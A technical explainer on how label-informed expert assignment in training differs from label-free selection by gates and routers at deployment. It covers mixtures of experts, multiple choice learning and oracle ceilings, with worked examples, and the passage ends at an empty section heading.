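# Gaps between label-informed assignment in training and label-free selection at deployment

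## What the gap is and how its size is stated

Many machine-learning systems contain several alternatives where a simpler system would have one. A mixture of experts uses a gate to weight its sub-networks or pick among them. A segmentation model may draw three outlines for a single click. An online service may keep a dozen language models and send each question to one of them, and a program may sample twenty answers from one model and submit only one. Experts, output heads, models and sampled answers all count as components here. Having several components helps because they fail on different inputs, so a user who could always pick the right one would do better than with any single component.

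During training, developers use the correct answer, or label, to decide which component learns from an example or which one counts as the right choice. This decision is called the assignment. Once the system is in use there is no label, so a selector (a gate, a confidence score or a router) has to choose using other available information. The system usually performs worse than it would if the label still guided the choice. It takes some care to state how large this gap is and what it is measured against.

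### Three uses of the label

Winner-takes-all training uses the label to choose which component learns from each example. It updates only the component with the lowest loss, which can't be computed without the label. Suppose two experts have to predict a label that is 0 or 1, and before training expert A leans slightly toward 0 and expert B slightly toward 1, whatever the input. Examples labeled 0 all go to A and examples labeled 1 all go to B, which strengthens each lean until A always answers 0 and B always answers 1. The training loss is then close to zero because it counts only the winner, even though neither expert has learned anything about the inputs. To choose the right expert at deployment, the selector has to predict the label itself.

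The label can also supply the target that a selector learns to predict. In *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model*, Crosse, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba and colleagues (2026) trained selectors to choose among five models that predict whether a student will drop out of an online course. For each student in the training data, the target was the model that had given the highest probability to the actual outcome. In *Generalist Representation, Specialist Detection*, Lan, Gao and colleagues (2026) used softer targets for detectors of anomalies in time series. They simulated series with known anomalies, scored every detector on each series, and turned the scores into proportions, so that two detectors that performed almost equally well received almost equal shares. They trained a router to predict these proportions but did not give the labels to the detectors.

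*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses labels in evaluation to compute "oracle accuracy", the share of questions that at least one language model in a pool answers correctly. The paper treats this as an upper bound on a router's accuracy, since a working router never sees the labels.

The risks depend on how the labels are used. Labels that steer training shape the components and can leave the selector with the entire original problem, as in A and B. Labels used to construct targets pass on any arbitrary choices they contain, so naming one model as the right choice when several are right adds noise. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) avoids this by having the router predict separately for each model whether it will be correct. Labels used only in evaluation cannot harm the system, but they can raise expectations that no selector could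 meet.

### Four levels of performance

Shihab and colleagues give formulas that separate those expectations from what is attainable. Rₘ is the score of component m on an example, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Z is the signal, which is everything the selector may look at before choosing, and s is the component it picks. E is the average over examples.

| Level | What chooses | Average score | Experts A and B |
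|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed choice | Nothing: the component with the best average handles every input | maxₘ E[Rₘ] | 50% |
| Learned selector | A trained rule that reads Z | E[Rₛ] | 70% |
| Best label-free selection | The best possible rule that reads Z | E[maxₘ E(Rₘ ∣ Z)] | 80% |
| Oracle selection | The label | E[maxₘ Rₘ] | 100% |

The oracle and the best label-free selection both take a maximum and an average, but in a different order. The oracle takes the maximum score on each example, then averages over examples. A label-free selector has to treat all examples that share a signal the same way, so the best it can do is average each component's score over those examples and then take the highest average.

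Selecting a component from Z alone can never give a higher expected score than selecting the best component on each example. On any single example, no component scores more than the best one. Averaging over the examples with the same Z preserves this inequality, so E(Rₘ ∣ Z) is at most E(maxₖ Rₖ ∣ Z) for every component m, including the one the best selector picks. Averaging over Z then gives the result. The two expected scores are equal exactly when, apart from cases of probability zero, each value of Z has a component that no other component beats on any example with that value. This can happen even if Z does not reveal the label. Z is useless for selection when the same component has the highest expected score for every value of Z.

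The last column of the table is for the earlier example with two experts. Half of the labels are 0 and half are 1, so either expert alone scores 50%. The oracle picks A for every 0 and B for every 1 and scores 100%. Suppose the input contains a hint that matches the label 80% of the time. A selector that follows the hint scores 80%, and no other rule based on the hint does better. If a trained selector scores 70%, it gains 20 points over the best fixed choice, compared with the oracle's 50, so it recovers 40% of the gap. Of the remaining 30 points, 10 are learnable, meaning that better training could recover them from the same input. The other 20 can't be recovered from this input with any amount of data or any size of network.

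Only a better signal would help with those 20. Lan and colleagues prove the same ordering for graded scores and for sets of several detectors, and they call the distance between the best label-free selection and the oracle the "information gap". They also show that a signal that can be computed from another cannot have a higher best attainable score. Discarding part of the input therefore never raises this score, and adding features never lowers it, although extra features may well make the selector harder to train.

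A learned selector's performance can fall outside the range set by the levels on either side of it in the table. The best label-free selection can never do worse than the best fixed choice, because always picking the same component is itself a permissible rule, but a trained selector can do worse. In Crosse and colleagues' main setting, the strongest of the five dropout models was right for 76.2% of students and the oracle for 82.5%, while every selector they trained was right for between 74.3% and 75.3%.

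How much a selector appears to help depends on how the fixed model it is compared with was chosen. The 76.2% belongs to the model that did best on the test students, which nobody could have known in advance. In a larger run, with 8,000 students for training and 2,000 for testing, a network trained to imitate the oracle's choices scored 75.3%. This tied with the fixed model that did best on the test students, and was 0.9 points higher than the 74.4% scored by the model a developer would have picked from training accuracy.

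The best label-free selection is usually the hardest level to measure. When a selector fails, a different type of model might still extract more from the signal, so Shihab and colleagues warn against treating the failure as proof that the signal contains nothing more. They can put a confidence interval on this ceiling only where the signal takes a limited number of values, such as a task category. Each value is then assigned the component most often correct on it, and the ceiling is the sum of the shares of all examples that these components get right on the values assigned to them. For A and B, that is 40% plus 40%.

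### The recovered fraction

The 40% in the example is the recovered fraction, which is the selector's gain over the best fixed choice divided by the oracle's gain over that same choice. The measure comes from research on algorithm selection, which tries to choose the best solver for each instance of a problem such as scheduling or logical satisfiability. Researchers in that field call the best fixed choice the single best solver and the oracle the virtual best solver. According to the survey *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), large gains require solvers that complement one another and features that are informative and take little computation. On the ladder, complementary solvers raise the oracle above the best fixed choice, and informative features raise the best label-free selection toward the oracle.

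*The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff, 2018) reports the fraction of the gap that remains instead of the fraction recovered, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than the single best solver. The 2017 winner left 0.38 of the gap on average. The two weakest entries left 2.10 and 2.51, so they were worse than the single best solver by more than the full gap between it and the oracle.

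A recovered fraction is hard to interpret without knowing the maximum possible, the averaging method and the size of the gap. With the 80% hint, no selector for A and B could recover more than 60% of the gap, so the selector that recovers 40% has achieved two-thirds of what was possible. In *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026), a selector with a budget of ten seconds closes about 73% of the gap in mean cost. With sixty seconds, and with the solvers' ranks in place of cost, the figure is 48% if the average gain is divided by the average gap, and 76% if the ratios for individual instances are averaged and ties are left out. Shihab and colleagues' strongest language-model router recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% on four benchmarks, but they treat the measure as secondary because it varies widely when the gap is small.

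Studies also differ in what they compare routers against. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes the RouteLLM project's "performance gap recovered", which uses the gap between a weak model and a strong one, without an oracle. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) measure routers against a random mix of two models at equal cost, a different baseline from the best fixed choice.

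### Components that answer at random

The oracle must be defined more precisely when the components are language models that sample their answers. If a model solves a problem in half of its attempts, its score on that problem depends on which attempt was recorded. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, separates two ceilings that benchmarks tend to merge. A system that chooses one model before any answers are generated has an expected score no higher than the highest success probability in the pool. An oracle that sees all the answers and accepts any correct one can do far better. If ten models each succeed 10% of the time, independently, the one-model ceiling is 10%, while the chance that at least one model is right is 65%.

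On the ladder, the one-model ceiling is the best result a label-free selector could achieve if it read the whole question and used it perfectly. The oracle's further gain comes from chance variation in the sampled answers, which no selector can exploit by choosing beforehand. Chen concludes that a percentage of "the routing gap" is undefined until one names the policy the gap is measured against.

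*When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026), a follow-up experiment, measured these levels by drawing 30 answers from each of three models for all 500 problems of the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. The best single model was right 96.13% of the time. Picking the model with the highest estimated success rate on each problem would give 97.40%, and accepting any correct answer from one draw per model would add another 0.59 points. If the benchmark had kept only one answer per model for each problem, the reported oracle accuracy would have been anywhere from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which answers it kept. The 97.40% is also an estimate, which uses the same samples to pick the best model for each problem and to score that choice.

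The same problem appeared in the 2015 competition, where most entries did no better than the single best solver on one set of randomly generated satisfiability problems, although the oracle appeared to be twelve times faster. Lindauer and colleagues attribute this mainly to noise. The solvers were randomized and the data held only one run of each, so an oracle that picked the luckiest run looked better than any solver really was. They advised against using that set. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) accordingly defines its oracle by each model's expected performance on a prompt, which evaluators can only estimate from repeated runs.

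### What a wrong choice costs

A natural way to grade a selector is to count how often it agrees with the oracle. The count turns out to be half of an exact formula. Let m* be the component the oracle picks on an example and s the one the selector picks. The selector's loss on that example is the score of m* minus the score of s. Where the two picks coincide the loss is zero, so the average loss comes entirely from the examples on which they differ:

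oracle − selector = P(s ≠ m*) × E[score of m* − score of s ∣ s ≠ m*]

The selector's shortfall equals the misselection rate times the average score lost per misselection. The formula is exact and holds for graded scores as well as for right and wrong answers. For A and B at 70%, the selector picks the wrong expert 30% of the time, and each wrong pick turns a correct answer into a wrong one, losing 100 points, so the shortfall is 30 points.

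The same arithmetic gives the learnable part of the gap. Suppose the selector reached 70% accuracy by following the hint in all but a random sixth of cases. Each departure from the hint lowers the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 20%. A 60-point loss in one-sixth of cases lowers overall accuracy by 10 points, which better training could recover.

Selection accuracy measures how often a selector misselects, but not how much performance is lost each time. For example, if the pool gains an exact copy of each expert and the oracle always takes the original, a selector that finds the right answer 70% of the time but chooses between original and copy at random now agrees with the oracle in only 35% of cases. The misselection rate rises to 65%, but the average loss per misselection falls from 100 points to about 46, so the selector's performance is unchanged.

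Selection accuracy can rank the worse of two selectors higher. Suppose one component is better by 1 point on 90% of inputs, and another is better by 50 points on the remaining 10%. Always picking the first gives 90% selection accuracy but an average loss of 5 points, while always picking the second gives 10% accuracy and an average loss of 0.9 points.

Real selectors show both effects. Two of those that Crosse and colleagues trained agreed with the oracle on 51% and 36% of students. Their shortfalls were 8.9 and 10.1 points, so the average loss per misselection was about 18 points for the more accurate selector and 16 for the other. (The accuracies in the same paper imply shortfalls of 7.3 and 8.2 points, though the two sets of figures should match. In both sets, the selector with 15 points more agreement performed only roughly one point better.) This is mostly because of ties. For 78% of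 the students in the training data, at least two of the five models were right, so missing the oracle's pick often did not reduce performance. In multi-agent path finding, where a planner routes many robots without collisions, *No Panacea in Planning* (2024) found that good selection accuracy did not guarantee a small gap to the oracle, and that in most cases a small gap required giving up some accuracy. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026) likewise reports that final task accuracy can be high even when the router's accuracy is low, because it depends on which errors the router makes.

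*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) applies the same logic to public health. In its example, an authority adopts a clean-air policy only if it expects the policy to avert more than 500 strokes a year. Learning the true number has value only if it changes the decision, and the value is then the distance between that number and 500. The average of this value is the "expected value of perfect information", which corresponds to the oracle's gain over the best fixed choice. Learning only one of the uncertain quantities is worth the same or less on average, and that value corresponds to the gain of the best label-free selection.

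The identity suggests weighting training examples by how much the choice of solver affects performance. Lindauer and colleagues observe that the choice hardly matters where all solvers perform alike and is crucial where all but one fail. For evaluation, the benchmark library *ASlib* (2015) already included a "misclassification penalty", the difference in performance between the selected algorithm and the best one. The average of this penalty is exactly the shortfall in the formula. Where only the misselection rate is available and answers are either right or wrong, the shortfall cannot exceed that rate, because each misselection can lose at most one correct answer. Bounds based on the identity matter for both language-model adapters and safety classifiers.

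## Mixtures of experts: shares computed from the label, a gate that sees only the input

Jacobs and colleagues introduced the mixture of experts in 1991, and Jordan and Jacobs trained it in 1994 with expectation-maximisation (EM), a method for fitting models that contain a hidden variable. Here the hidden variable is which expert lies behind each label. For an input x, every expert k gives each possible label y a probability pₖ(y ∣ x). The gate gives every expert a weight gₖ(x), and the weights sum to one. The mixture predicts with the weighted average:

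p(y ∣ x) = Σₖ gₖ(x) pₖ(y ∣ x)

EM alternates between two steps. It begins by dividing each training example among the experts. Expert k's share is its responsibility:

rₖ(x, y) = gₖ(x) pₖ(y ∣ x) / Σⱼ gⱼ(x) pⱼ(y ∣ x)

This is Bayes' rule, where the gate's weight is the probability of an expert before the label is seen and the responsibility is its probability afterwards. If the gate weights two experts equally and one gives the true label three times the probability the other does, their responsibilities are 75% and 25%. EM then trains each expert on the examples, weighting each example by the expert's responsibility for it, and trains the gate to predict the responsibilities from the input. The updated experts and gate give new responsibilities, and the cycle repeats.

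Responsibilities are a soft form of assignment, and nobody can compute them without y. The gate has to predict them from x alone.

### How close the gate can come

EM measures the mismatch between responsibilities and gate with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σₖ rₖ log(rₖ/gₖ). It is zero when the two agree, and it grows when the gate gives little weight to an expert with a large responsibility. For a given x, let r̄ₖ(x) be the average of rₖ(x, y) over the labels that occur with that input. Splitting the logarithm gives

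Σₖ rₖ log(rₖ/gₖ) = Σₖ rₖ log(rₖ/r̄ₖ) + Σₖ rₖ log(r̄ₖ/gₖ)

Averaging over the labels turns the rₖ in front of the last logarithm into r̄ₖ, so

E[KL(r ‖ g) ∣ x] = E[KL(r ‖ r̄) ∣ x] + KL(r̄ ‖ g)

Only the last term depends on the gate, and it is zero when g equals r̄. The best gate therefore outputs the average responsibility given the input. If the gate is too simple or poorly trained, the last term adds to the others, but better training can remove it.

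The other term remains, and its average over inputs is the conditional mutual information I(Z; Y ∣ X), where Z is an expert drawn with probabilities r. (In the previous section, Z was the selector's signal, which here is the input X.) The term measures how much the label reveals about the expert when the input is already known. It is zero if the gate gives all its weight to one expert for each input, or if the experts that share the weight make the same prediction.

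Suppose the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability and nothing in the input predicts it. Expert A gives label 0 a probability of 90%, expert B gives label 1 a probability of 90%, and the gate weights them equally. When the label is 0, the responsibilities are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and when it is 1 they flip. Both average 0.5, so the 50/50 gate is already the best one. Another round of EM leaves the gate and experts unchanged, because 90% of A's weighted examples have label 0 and 90% of B's have label 1. The uncertainty about which expert is responsible is 1 bit before the label is known and 0.47 bits afterwards. The label therefore provides about 0.53 bits of information about the expert, which no gate can get from the input alone.

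The loss is one bit for the fully certain experts from the previous section. With the 80% hint from that example, the best gate would be 80/20 and the loss would fall to 0.72 bits.

### Why the mixture likelihood still matches deployment

The mixture with the 50/50 gate nonetheless predicts as well as any model could, since it gives each label its true probability of 50%. EM works to increase log p(y ∣ x), the log-likelihood of the whole mixture. In that quantity the gate's weights come from the input, exactly as they do in use, and the label enters only as the outcome to be scored. The responsibilities are an intermediate step, and the likelihood already includes a charge for them:

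log p(y ∣ x) = Σₖ rₖ log pₖ(y ∣ x) − KL(r ‖ g)

This follows from the definition of responsibility, because gₖpₖ/rₖ equals p(y ∣ x) for every expert. The sum is the experts' loss when the label determines how much weight each expert gets. The divergence is the loss added because the gate could not predict those weights from the input. In the example, the experts' weighted loss is 0.47 bits and the divergence is 0.53 bits, which add up to 1 bit, the loss from predicting a fair coin. A developer who tracked only the experts' weighted loss would see 0.47 bits, which the system can't achieve in use. Specialization also doesn't improve the likelihood if the gate can't predict from the input which expert to use. Two identical experts that both answer 50% score the same as A and B.

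Winner-takes-all training, a form of hard assignment, leaves the gate's weight out of the loss, which is why the training loss of A and B could fall to zero in the earlier example. Another form picks the expert with the highest gₖpₖ and keeps the gate's weight in the loss. This loss is never lower than the full mixture's loss, because one term of a sum of probabilities cannot exceed the sum.

Using only the top expert at deployment also creates a mismatch with training on the full mixture. With the 90% experts and a tied gate, whichever expert the system picks gives the true label 90% half the time and 10% the other half. The average loss is 1.74 bits, against 1 bit for the mixture. If the experts were trained as a mixture with the best possible gate, using the top expert alone can never lower this expected loss, because the gate could have put all its weight on that expert. Sparse language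 models usually avoid the mismatch by running only the top few experts during training as well, though expert-choice routing, in which experts pick tokens, creates a different mismatch.

Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026), in *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, prove that training reaches a good solution in one setting, which a sound objective alone does not guarantee. Each of m true experts has its own cluster of inputs and a linear rule that produces the labels, with some noise. A gradient-based form of EM fits such data to almost any desired accuracy if the model has on the order of m log m experts, enough for randomly placed gates to land in every cluster. The proof requires the clusters to be far apart, so the input nearly identifies the expert and I(Z; Y ∣ X) is close to zero. The guarantee therefore covers a case in which the label would give the gate little extra information.

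### Assignments fixed in advance

Responsibilities keep changing as the experts learn. Some developers instead decide beforehand which expert will learn from which example.

In *Hard Mixtures of Experts for Large Scale Weakly Supervised Vision*, Gross, Ranzato and Szlam (2017) trained a mixture of experts to predict hashtags for about 100 million Flickr photos. They trained one ordinary network, grouped the photos into 50 clusters by the network's internal features, and trained a separate expert on each cluster. A new photo goes to the expert with the nearest cluster center, the same rule that assigned the training photos. Labels helped shape the features but did not determine which expert an individual photo went to. Earlier vision systems had grouped the classes instead, so their gates had to guess a photo's class group to send it to the right expert.

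On the researchers' score for the top-ranked tag, a single 34-layer network reached 3.31%, the 50 experts reached 6.77%, and oracle selection reached 9.7%. So even with the same rule in training and deployment, the deployed selector scored 2.9 points below the oracle. Probably no gate could close the whole gap, because the oracle gets fifty tries at naming a tag and some will succeed by luck. The hard split also has a drawback, since each expert trains on only a fraction of the data. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million photos, fifty experts barely changed the error of the top prediction (30.43% against 30.64%) and raised the top-five error from 10.69% to 11.7%.

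With language models, it is more convenient to assign text to experts by the source of each document. In *DEMIX Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) gave a model one expert for each of eight domains, such as court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments. During training, all the text of a document goes to its domain's expert. The label for a language model is the next token, not the domain, but the domain can also be unavailable at deployment. In that case, the researchers estimate the domain from the text and weight the experts accordingly, which adds no parameters.

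Weighting the experts helped even when the domain was known. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On the training domains, the smallest model scored 18.4 with the true domain's expert and 17.8 with a weighted mixture. The largest scored 13.8 and 13.4, and the mixture also did better at the two sizes in between. A conventional model trained on equal amounts of each domain scored 19.9 at the smallest size and 13.6 at the largest, where it beat the single expert. Sending a document to the expert that matches its domain label is therefore not oracle selection. Domains overlap and vary internally, so an expert from another domain can help.

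*Terrain Traversal Without Motion Priors* (Ly, Le and colleagues, 2026) directly tests what happens when a predicted assignment replaces a known one. Its simulated humanoid robot has five experts, one each for rough ground, stairs up, stairs down, gaps and hurdles. During training, the simulator supplies the true terrain class, and the expert for that class always runs. A separate classifier learns to predict the class from a sensed map of ground heights and acts as the gate at deployment. The classifier is right 97.1% of the time, but training never exposes the experts to its mistakes.

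The researchers then forced different choices on finished systems. The table gives the change in return (the total reward the robot collects) relative to the deployed gate. A drop of more than 100% means the return was negative.

| How the gate was trained | Top expert only | Random expert at every step | Equal weights | True terrain class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the true terrain class (four systems) | +1.8% to +7% | −55% to −61% | −34% to −41% | +0.4% to +13% |
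| Jointly with the experts, without the class | −101% | −121% | −5% | not applicable |

The last column shows the loss from not knowing the terrain. It was negligible for the system with the highest return and between 9% and 13% for the other three. Even an accurate gate can hurt performance here, because one badly chosen step changes the position from which the robot takes the next. Part of the loss seems to come from the deployed gate mixing in other experts when it is uncertain, since all four systems did slightly better without this.

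These four systems were trained with only one expert running at a time, so picking the top expert at deployment did no harm, but weighting all the experts equally did. The jointly trained system shows the reverse pattern. Its gate had settled close to equal weights and its experts worked only as an average, so keeping the top expert and removing the other four ruined its performance. Whether hard or soft selection is safer depends on how the experts were combined in training.

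The random condition probably exaggerates the harm of a wrong choice, because it switches experts about 40 times a second. The experiment also does not show how much the robot needs five experts, since a single network did as well as the five jointly trained experts on the training terrain.

### Choosing a source with the reply in hand

Researchers working on dialogue systems met the same problem around 2019. In the Wizard of Wikipedia dataset, one speaker chooses a sentence from a pool of about 68 and writes a reply based on it. A system trained on these conversations has to make the same choice, and the recorded reply serves as the label. Kim, Ahn and Kim (2020), in *Sequential Latent Knowledge Selection for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, found that a selector built on the language model BERT identified the right sentence 23.4% of the time from the conversation alone and 78.2% when it could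 also read the reply. On a sample of 20 dialogues, people scored 17.1% without the reply and 83.7% with it.

*Learning to Select Knowledge for Response Generation in Dialog Systems* (Lian, Xie and colleagues, 2019) presents PostKS, a system that learns two selectors together. The posterior reads the conversation and the reply, while the prior reads only the conversation. During training, the posterior picks the sentence from which the system learns to write the reply, and a KL term pulls the prior toward the posterior. After deployment, the prior picks alone. The derivation for the gate applies unchanged, so the best prior is the average posterior, and it cannot use what the reply reveals about the sentence. The KL term also keeps the objective from overstating the performance of a system that averages over all the sentences, but PostKS writes from a single sampled one.

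Human judges preferred PostKS's replies to those of earlier systems, scoring them 1.02 against 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 2 for familiar topics. But Kim and colleagues found that PostKS picked the recorded sentence only 4.8% of the time, against 2.7% for random picks. Its accuracy was low mostly because it was trained without annotations and had to infer which sentence lay behind each reply. When Kim and colleagues added the recorded sentence as a training target, accuracy rose to 23.4%. Their own system, which also tracks the sentences used in earlier turns, reached 26.8%.

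*Bridging the Gap between Prior and Posterior Knowledge Selection* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2020) separates two causes of the remaining shortfall. The prior lacks the information in the reply, and the reply generator has been trained only on the posterior's well-chosen sentences. To address the first cause, the paper adds a module that predicts the words of the reply and passes them to the prior. This prediction is based on the conversation and the sentence pool, which the prior already receives, so it can make learning easier but cannot improve on the best selection possible without the label. To address the second, the paper trains the posterior first and then trains the generator on sentences chosen by the prior, as in deployment. This removes the mismatch between the generator's training and its use, even where the prior still chooses badly.

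Selection accuracy moved only to 27.7%, according to *Diverse and Faithful Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation via Sequential Posterior Inference* by Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023). During training, their own method finds the sentence that best helps the system reproduce the actual reply and uses it as a target alongside the recorded one. It reached 36.5% on familiar topics and 34.8% on new ones, where Chen and colleagues' system reached 19.4%.

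The reply does not account for the whole improvement, because a variant that trained its selector only on the recorded sentences picked slightly better, at 37.0% against 36.2% for the matching full version. The full version's replies stayed closer to their sources, scoring 49.2 on an automatic test of faithfulness against 40.4 for the variant. The rise from 23% to 36% shows that the early selectors had not used all the information in the conversation. The remaining gap to 78% is harder to interpret, because several sentences can often support a good reply and the accuracy score accepts only the one that the original speaker used.

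### The part a better gate could recover

*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how much of a mixture's error comes from the gate. It models each label as f₀(x), the average label for the input, plus noise that does not depend on the input. Its oracle assignment sends x to the expert whose prediction is closest to f₀(x). Unlike oracle selection, this assignment depends on the input alone. An expert's expected squared error is the squared distance between its prediction and f₀(x), plus the noise variance, which is the same for every expert. The closest expert is therefore the best choice possible without the label. This places the "oracle" on the third level of the performance ladder, the best label-free selection.

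The oracle assignment divides the inputs into regions, one for each expert. The region-assignment loss of a family of gates is the smallest average squared distance that any gate in the family achieves between its weights and the oracle's, which are 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the rest. He and colleagues show that the error of the best mixture in the family is at most a constant times the sum of this loss and the error that remains when every region uses its best expert. A second version of the loss ignores a strip along each boundary, where neighboring experts do about equally well and a wrong choice adds little error.

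Comparing the two versions shows what is wrong with a gate. If two regions meet at a point on a line, a gate that picks the top expert by a linear score can match them exactly. A softmax gate gives every expert some weight, so it blurs the boundary and has a positive loss, but its loss away from the boundary is tiny. If one region is a disk and the other is the ring around it, a linear softmax gate has a substantial loss even away from the boundary, however many experts the model has. A gate with quadratic scores can represent the circular boundary.

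Learning the gate from limited data adds a further error of roughly (Md/n) log(Mdn) for M experts, d input dimensions and n examples. Adding experts can therefore improve the fit while making the gate harder to learn. He et al. prove this for a procedure that tests many candidate gates on each new example before the experts learn from it. They intend the procedure as a theoretical benchmark, not a practical training method.

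A richer gate reduces the region-assignment loss, and more data reduces the error from learning on limited data, so both are learnable parts of the gap. Neither includes the part that can be closed only by seeing the label. In the example where experts A and B are fully certain and the label is unpredictable, f₀(x) is 0.5 and both experts are equally far from it. The theory breaks ties in favor of the first expert, so a gate that always picks A has zero region-assignment loss, even though it falls 50 points short of oracle selection.

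The example also shows why a mixture can do better than any selector. Equal weights on A and B give a prediction of 0.5, which lowers the expected squared error against the labels from 0.5 to 0.25. He and colleagues prove more generally that if the best blend of two experts in each region has a lower squared error than the best single expert at every point, a gate that runs only one expert has a higher error than the blend by at least that difference, however well it chooses.

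## Multiple choice learning: training only the best of several predictions

The likelihood of a mixture of experts penalizes every choice of expert that the gate cannot predict from the input. Multiple choice learning removes both the gate and this penalty. Several output heads each make a prediction, and the training loss counts only the best one, leaving the choice among them for later.

Guzman-Rivera, Batra and Kohli (2012), in *Multiple Choice Learning*, had particular choosers in mind. A photo editor could show several cutouts of an object and let the user click on the right one, or a translation system could pass its candidates to a second program for reranking. Developers usually trained such systems to give one good answer and then extracted the highest-scoring alternatives, which were often nearly identical. The paper instead proposed training the whole set of predictions together.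 For an input x with label y, the loss is

L(x, y) = minₖ ℓ(fₖ(x), y)

where fₖ is head k and ℓ is an ordinary loss for a single prediction. A set with one perfect answer has zero loss, however bad the other answers are. In one of the paper's photos, six heads drew outlines that got between 2% and 78% of the pixels wrong. The loss of the set is the 2%, while a head picked at random would get 31% wrong on average. Guzman-Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal measure would be how well the user or the second program does with the set, and they use the minimum as a general substitute.

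Their training procedure resembles k-means clustering. It assigns every example to the head with the lowest loss, retrains each head on its own examples, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Deep networks take too long to train for this to be practical. Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Multiple Choice Learning for Training Diverse Deep Ensembles*, merged the two stages into ordinary gradient training:

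1. Draw a small batch of labeled examples.
2. Run every head on every example in the batch.
3. Use the labels to compute each head's loss on each example.
4. For each example, find the head with the lowest loss, breaking ties arbitrarily.
5. Update only that head on that example, then draw the next batch.

This is winner-takes-all training. It ran five times faster than five rounds of the older procedure. The heads here were whole networks, though many later systems share most layers and separate only near the output. The 2016 paper reports only oracle scores because it leaves the choice among predictions to a later stage. Segment Anything and some language-model adapter systems use the same kind of loss but have to make that choice themselves.

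### A mixture with a fixed gate

Shen, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *Mixture Models for Diverse Machine Translation*, show that this loss belongs to a hard mixture of experts, in the form that keeps the gate's weight in the loss. If the gate gives all M experts the same weight, 1/M, the loss becomes

minₖ −log((1/M) pₖ(y ∣ x)) = log M + minₖ −log pₖ(y ∣ x)

The term log M is constant, so leaving it out does not affect training. But omitting it changes what the loss means, because log M is the penalty for not knowing which head to use (1 bit for two heads, 2 bits for four). For the fully certain experts A and B from the earlier example, this 1-bit penalty is the entire loss.

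The same term limits the loss from averaging the heads. The average probability of the correct answer is at least 1/M of the highest probability any head gives it, so the log-loss of the average exceeds the minimum loss by at most log M. This guarantees little about accuracy. If each of four heads puts all its probability on a different answer, and one of them is correct, the average gives all four answers 25%.

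### How the heads divide the answers

Suppose two heads have to sort photos into cats, dogs, ships and trucks. On the first cat photo, head 1 gives "cat" a probability of 30% and head 2 gives it 20%. The losses are 1.20 and 1.61, so only head 1 learns from the photo, and it will probably win the next cat photo by a wider margin. If head 1 also starts ahead on dogs, and head 2 on ships and trucks, head 1 ends up learning only from animals and head 2 only from vehicles. After training, the heads might respond to a photo of a ship like this:

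| | Cat | Dog | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 97% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Head 2 | 0% | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Average | 48.5% | 1.5% | 45% | 5% |

Oracle selection picks head 2 and gets the right answer. Picking the more confident head gives "cat", and so does averaging the heads' predictions.

Head 1 is confidently wrong because it was trained only on photos of cats and dogs, and every update lowered the probabilities it gives to "ship" and "truck". Its probabilities must add up to 100%, so it divides nearly all of that between "cat" and "dog" even when the photo shows a ship. An even split would signal uncertainty, but the loss doesn't encourage one because it ignores head 1's output on ship photos. Head 1's confidence reflects how well "cat" fits compared with "dog", not whether the photo shows an animal.

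The same thing happens in real networks. In *Why M Heads are Better than One* (Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper from the same group, four networks learned to classify photos from the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10. With winner-takes-all training, they divided the classes almost completely. Each network alone was right between 19% and 27% of the time. Averaging their probabilities gave 28.4% accuracy, and oracle selection gave 93.1%. Four networks trained independently reached 80.7% when averaged and 89.8% with oracle selection. Winner-takes-all training raised the oracle's accuracy by 3 points and lowered that of the deployable average by 52.

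The oracle's 93.1% accuracy depends little on how the classes are divided among the networks. When the researchers split the ten classes among four networks at random and trained each network only on its own classes, the oracle's accuracy averaged 91.8% over 100 such splits. Telling two or three classes apart is fairly easy, and the oracle uses the label for the harder task of deciding which group of classes the photo belongs to.

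The effect is even clearer with one head per class. *Confident Multiple Choice Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2017) trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 with the winner-takes-all loss. The oracle's error was 0.00%, while the average of the networks was wrong 76.9% of the time. Ten networks that each always predicted a different class, regardless of the image, would get the same oracle score.

### Collapse

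The heads do not always divide the examples. If one head starts slightly better on everything, it wins every example and only it improves, so its lead becomes permanent. Oracle selection then always picks that head and gains nothing over the best fixed choice. Shen and colleagues observed this in translation models that gave each expert its own decoder (the part that writes the translation) and updated the assignments after every batch. One expert translated well and the others scored close to zero. When the experts shared a decoder, each update also changed the losing experts, which made this collapse less likely.

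Heads can also collapse by becoming alike. One cause is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. If dropout is active when the heads compete, the winner is partly random, so every head learns from every kind of example. Shen and colleagues measured the similarity of three experts' translations using BLEU, which scores shared word sequences and gives identical texts 100. With dropout active throughout, similarity was 87.6 for the equal-weight hard mixture. When they switched dropout off for choosing the winner but kept it for the updates, similarity fell to 53.1. Translation quality, also measured in BLEU, fell from 66.1 to 62.6.

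Picking the wrong expert sometimes does little harm. When Shen and colleagues' models translated from Chinese, which often does not specify tense, one expert tended to use the past tense and another the present. Both translations can be acceptable, so a wrong pick matters much less here than picking the animal head for a ship.

### Letting more heads learn

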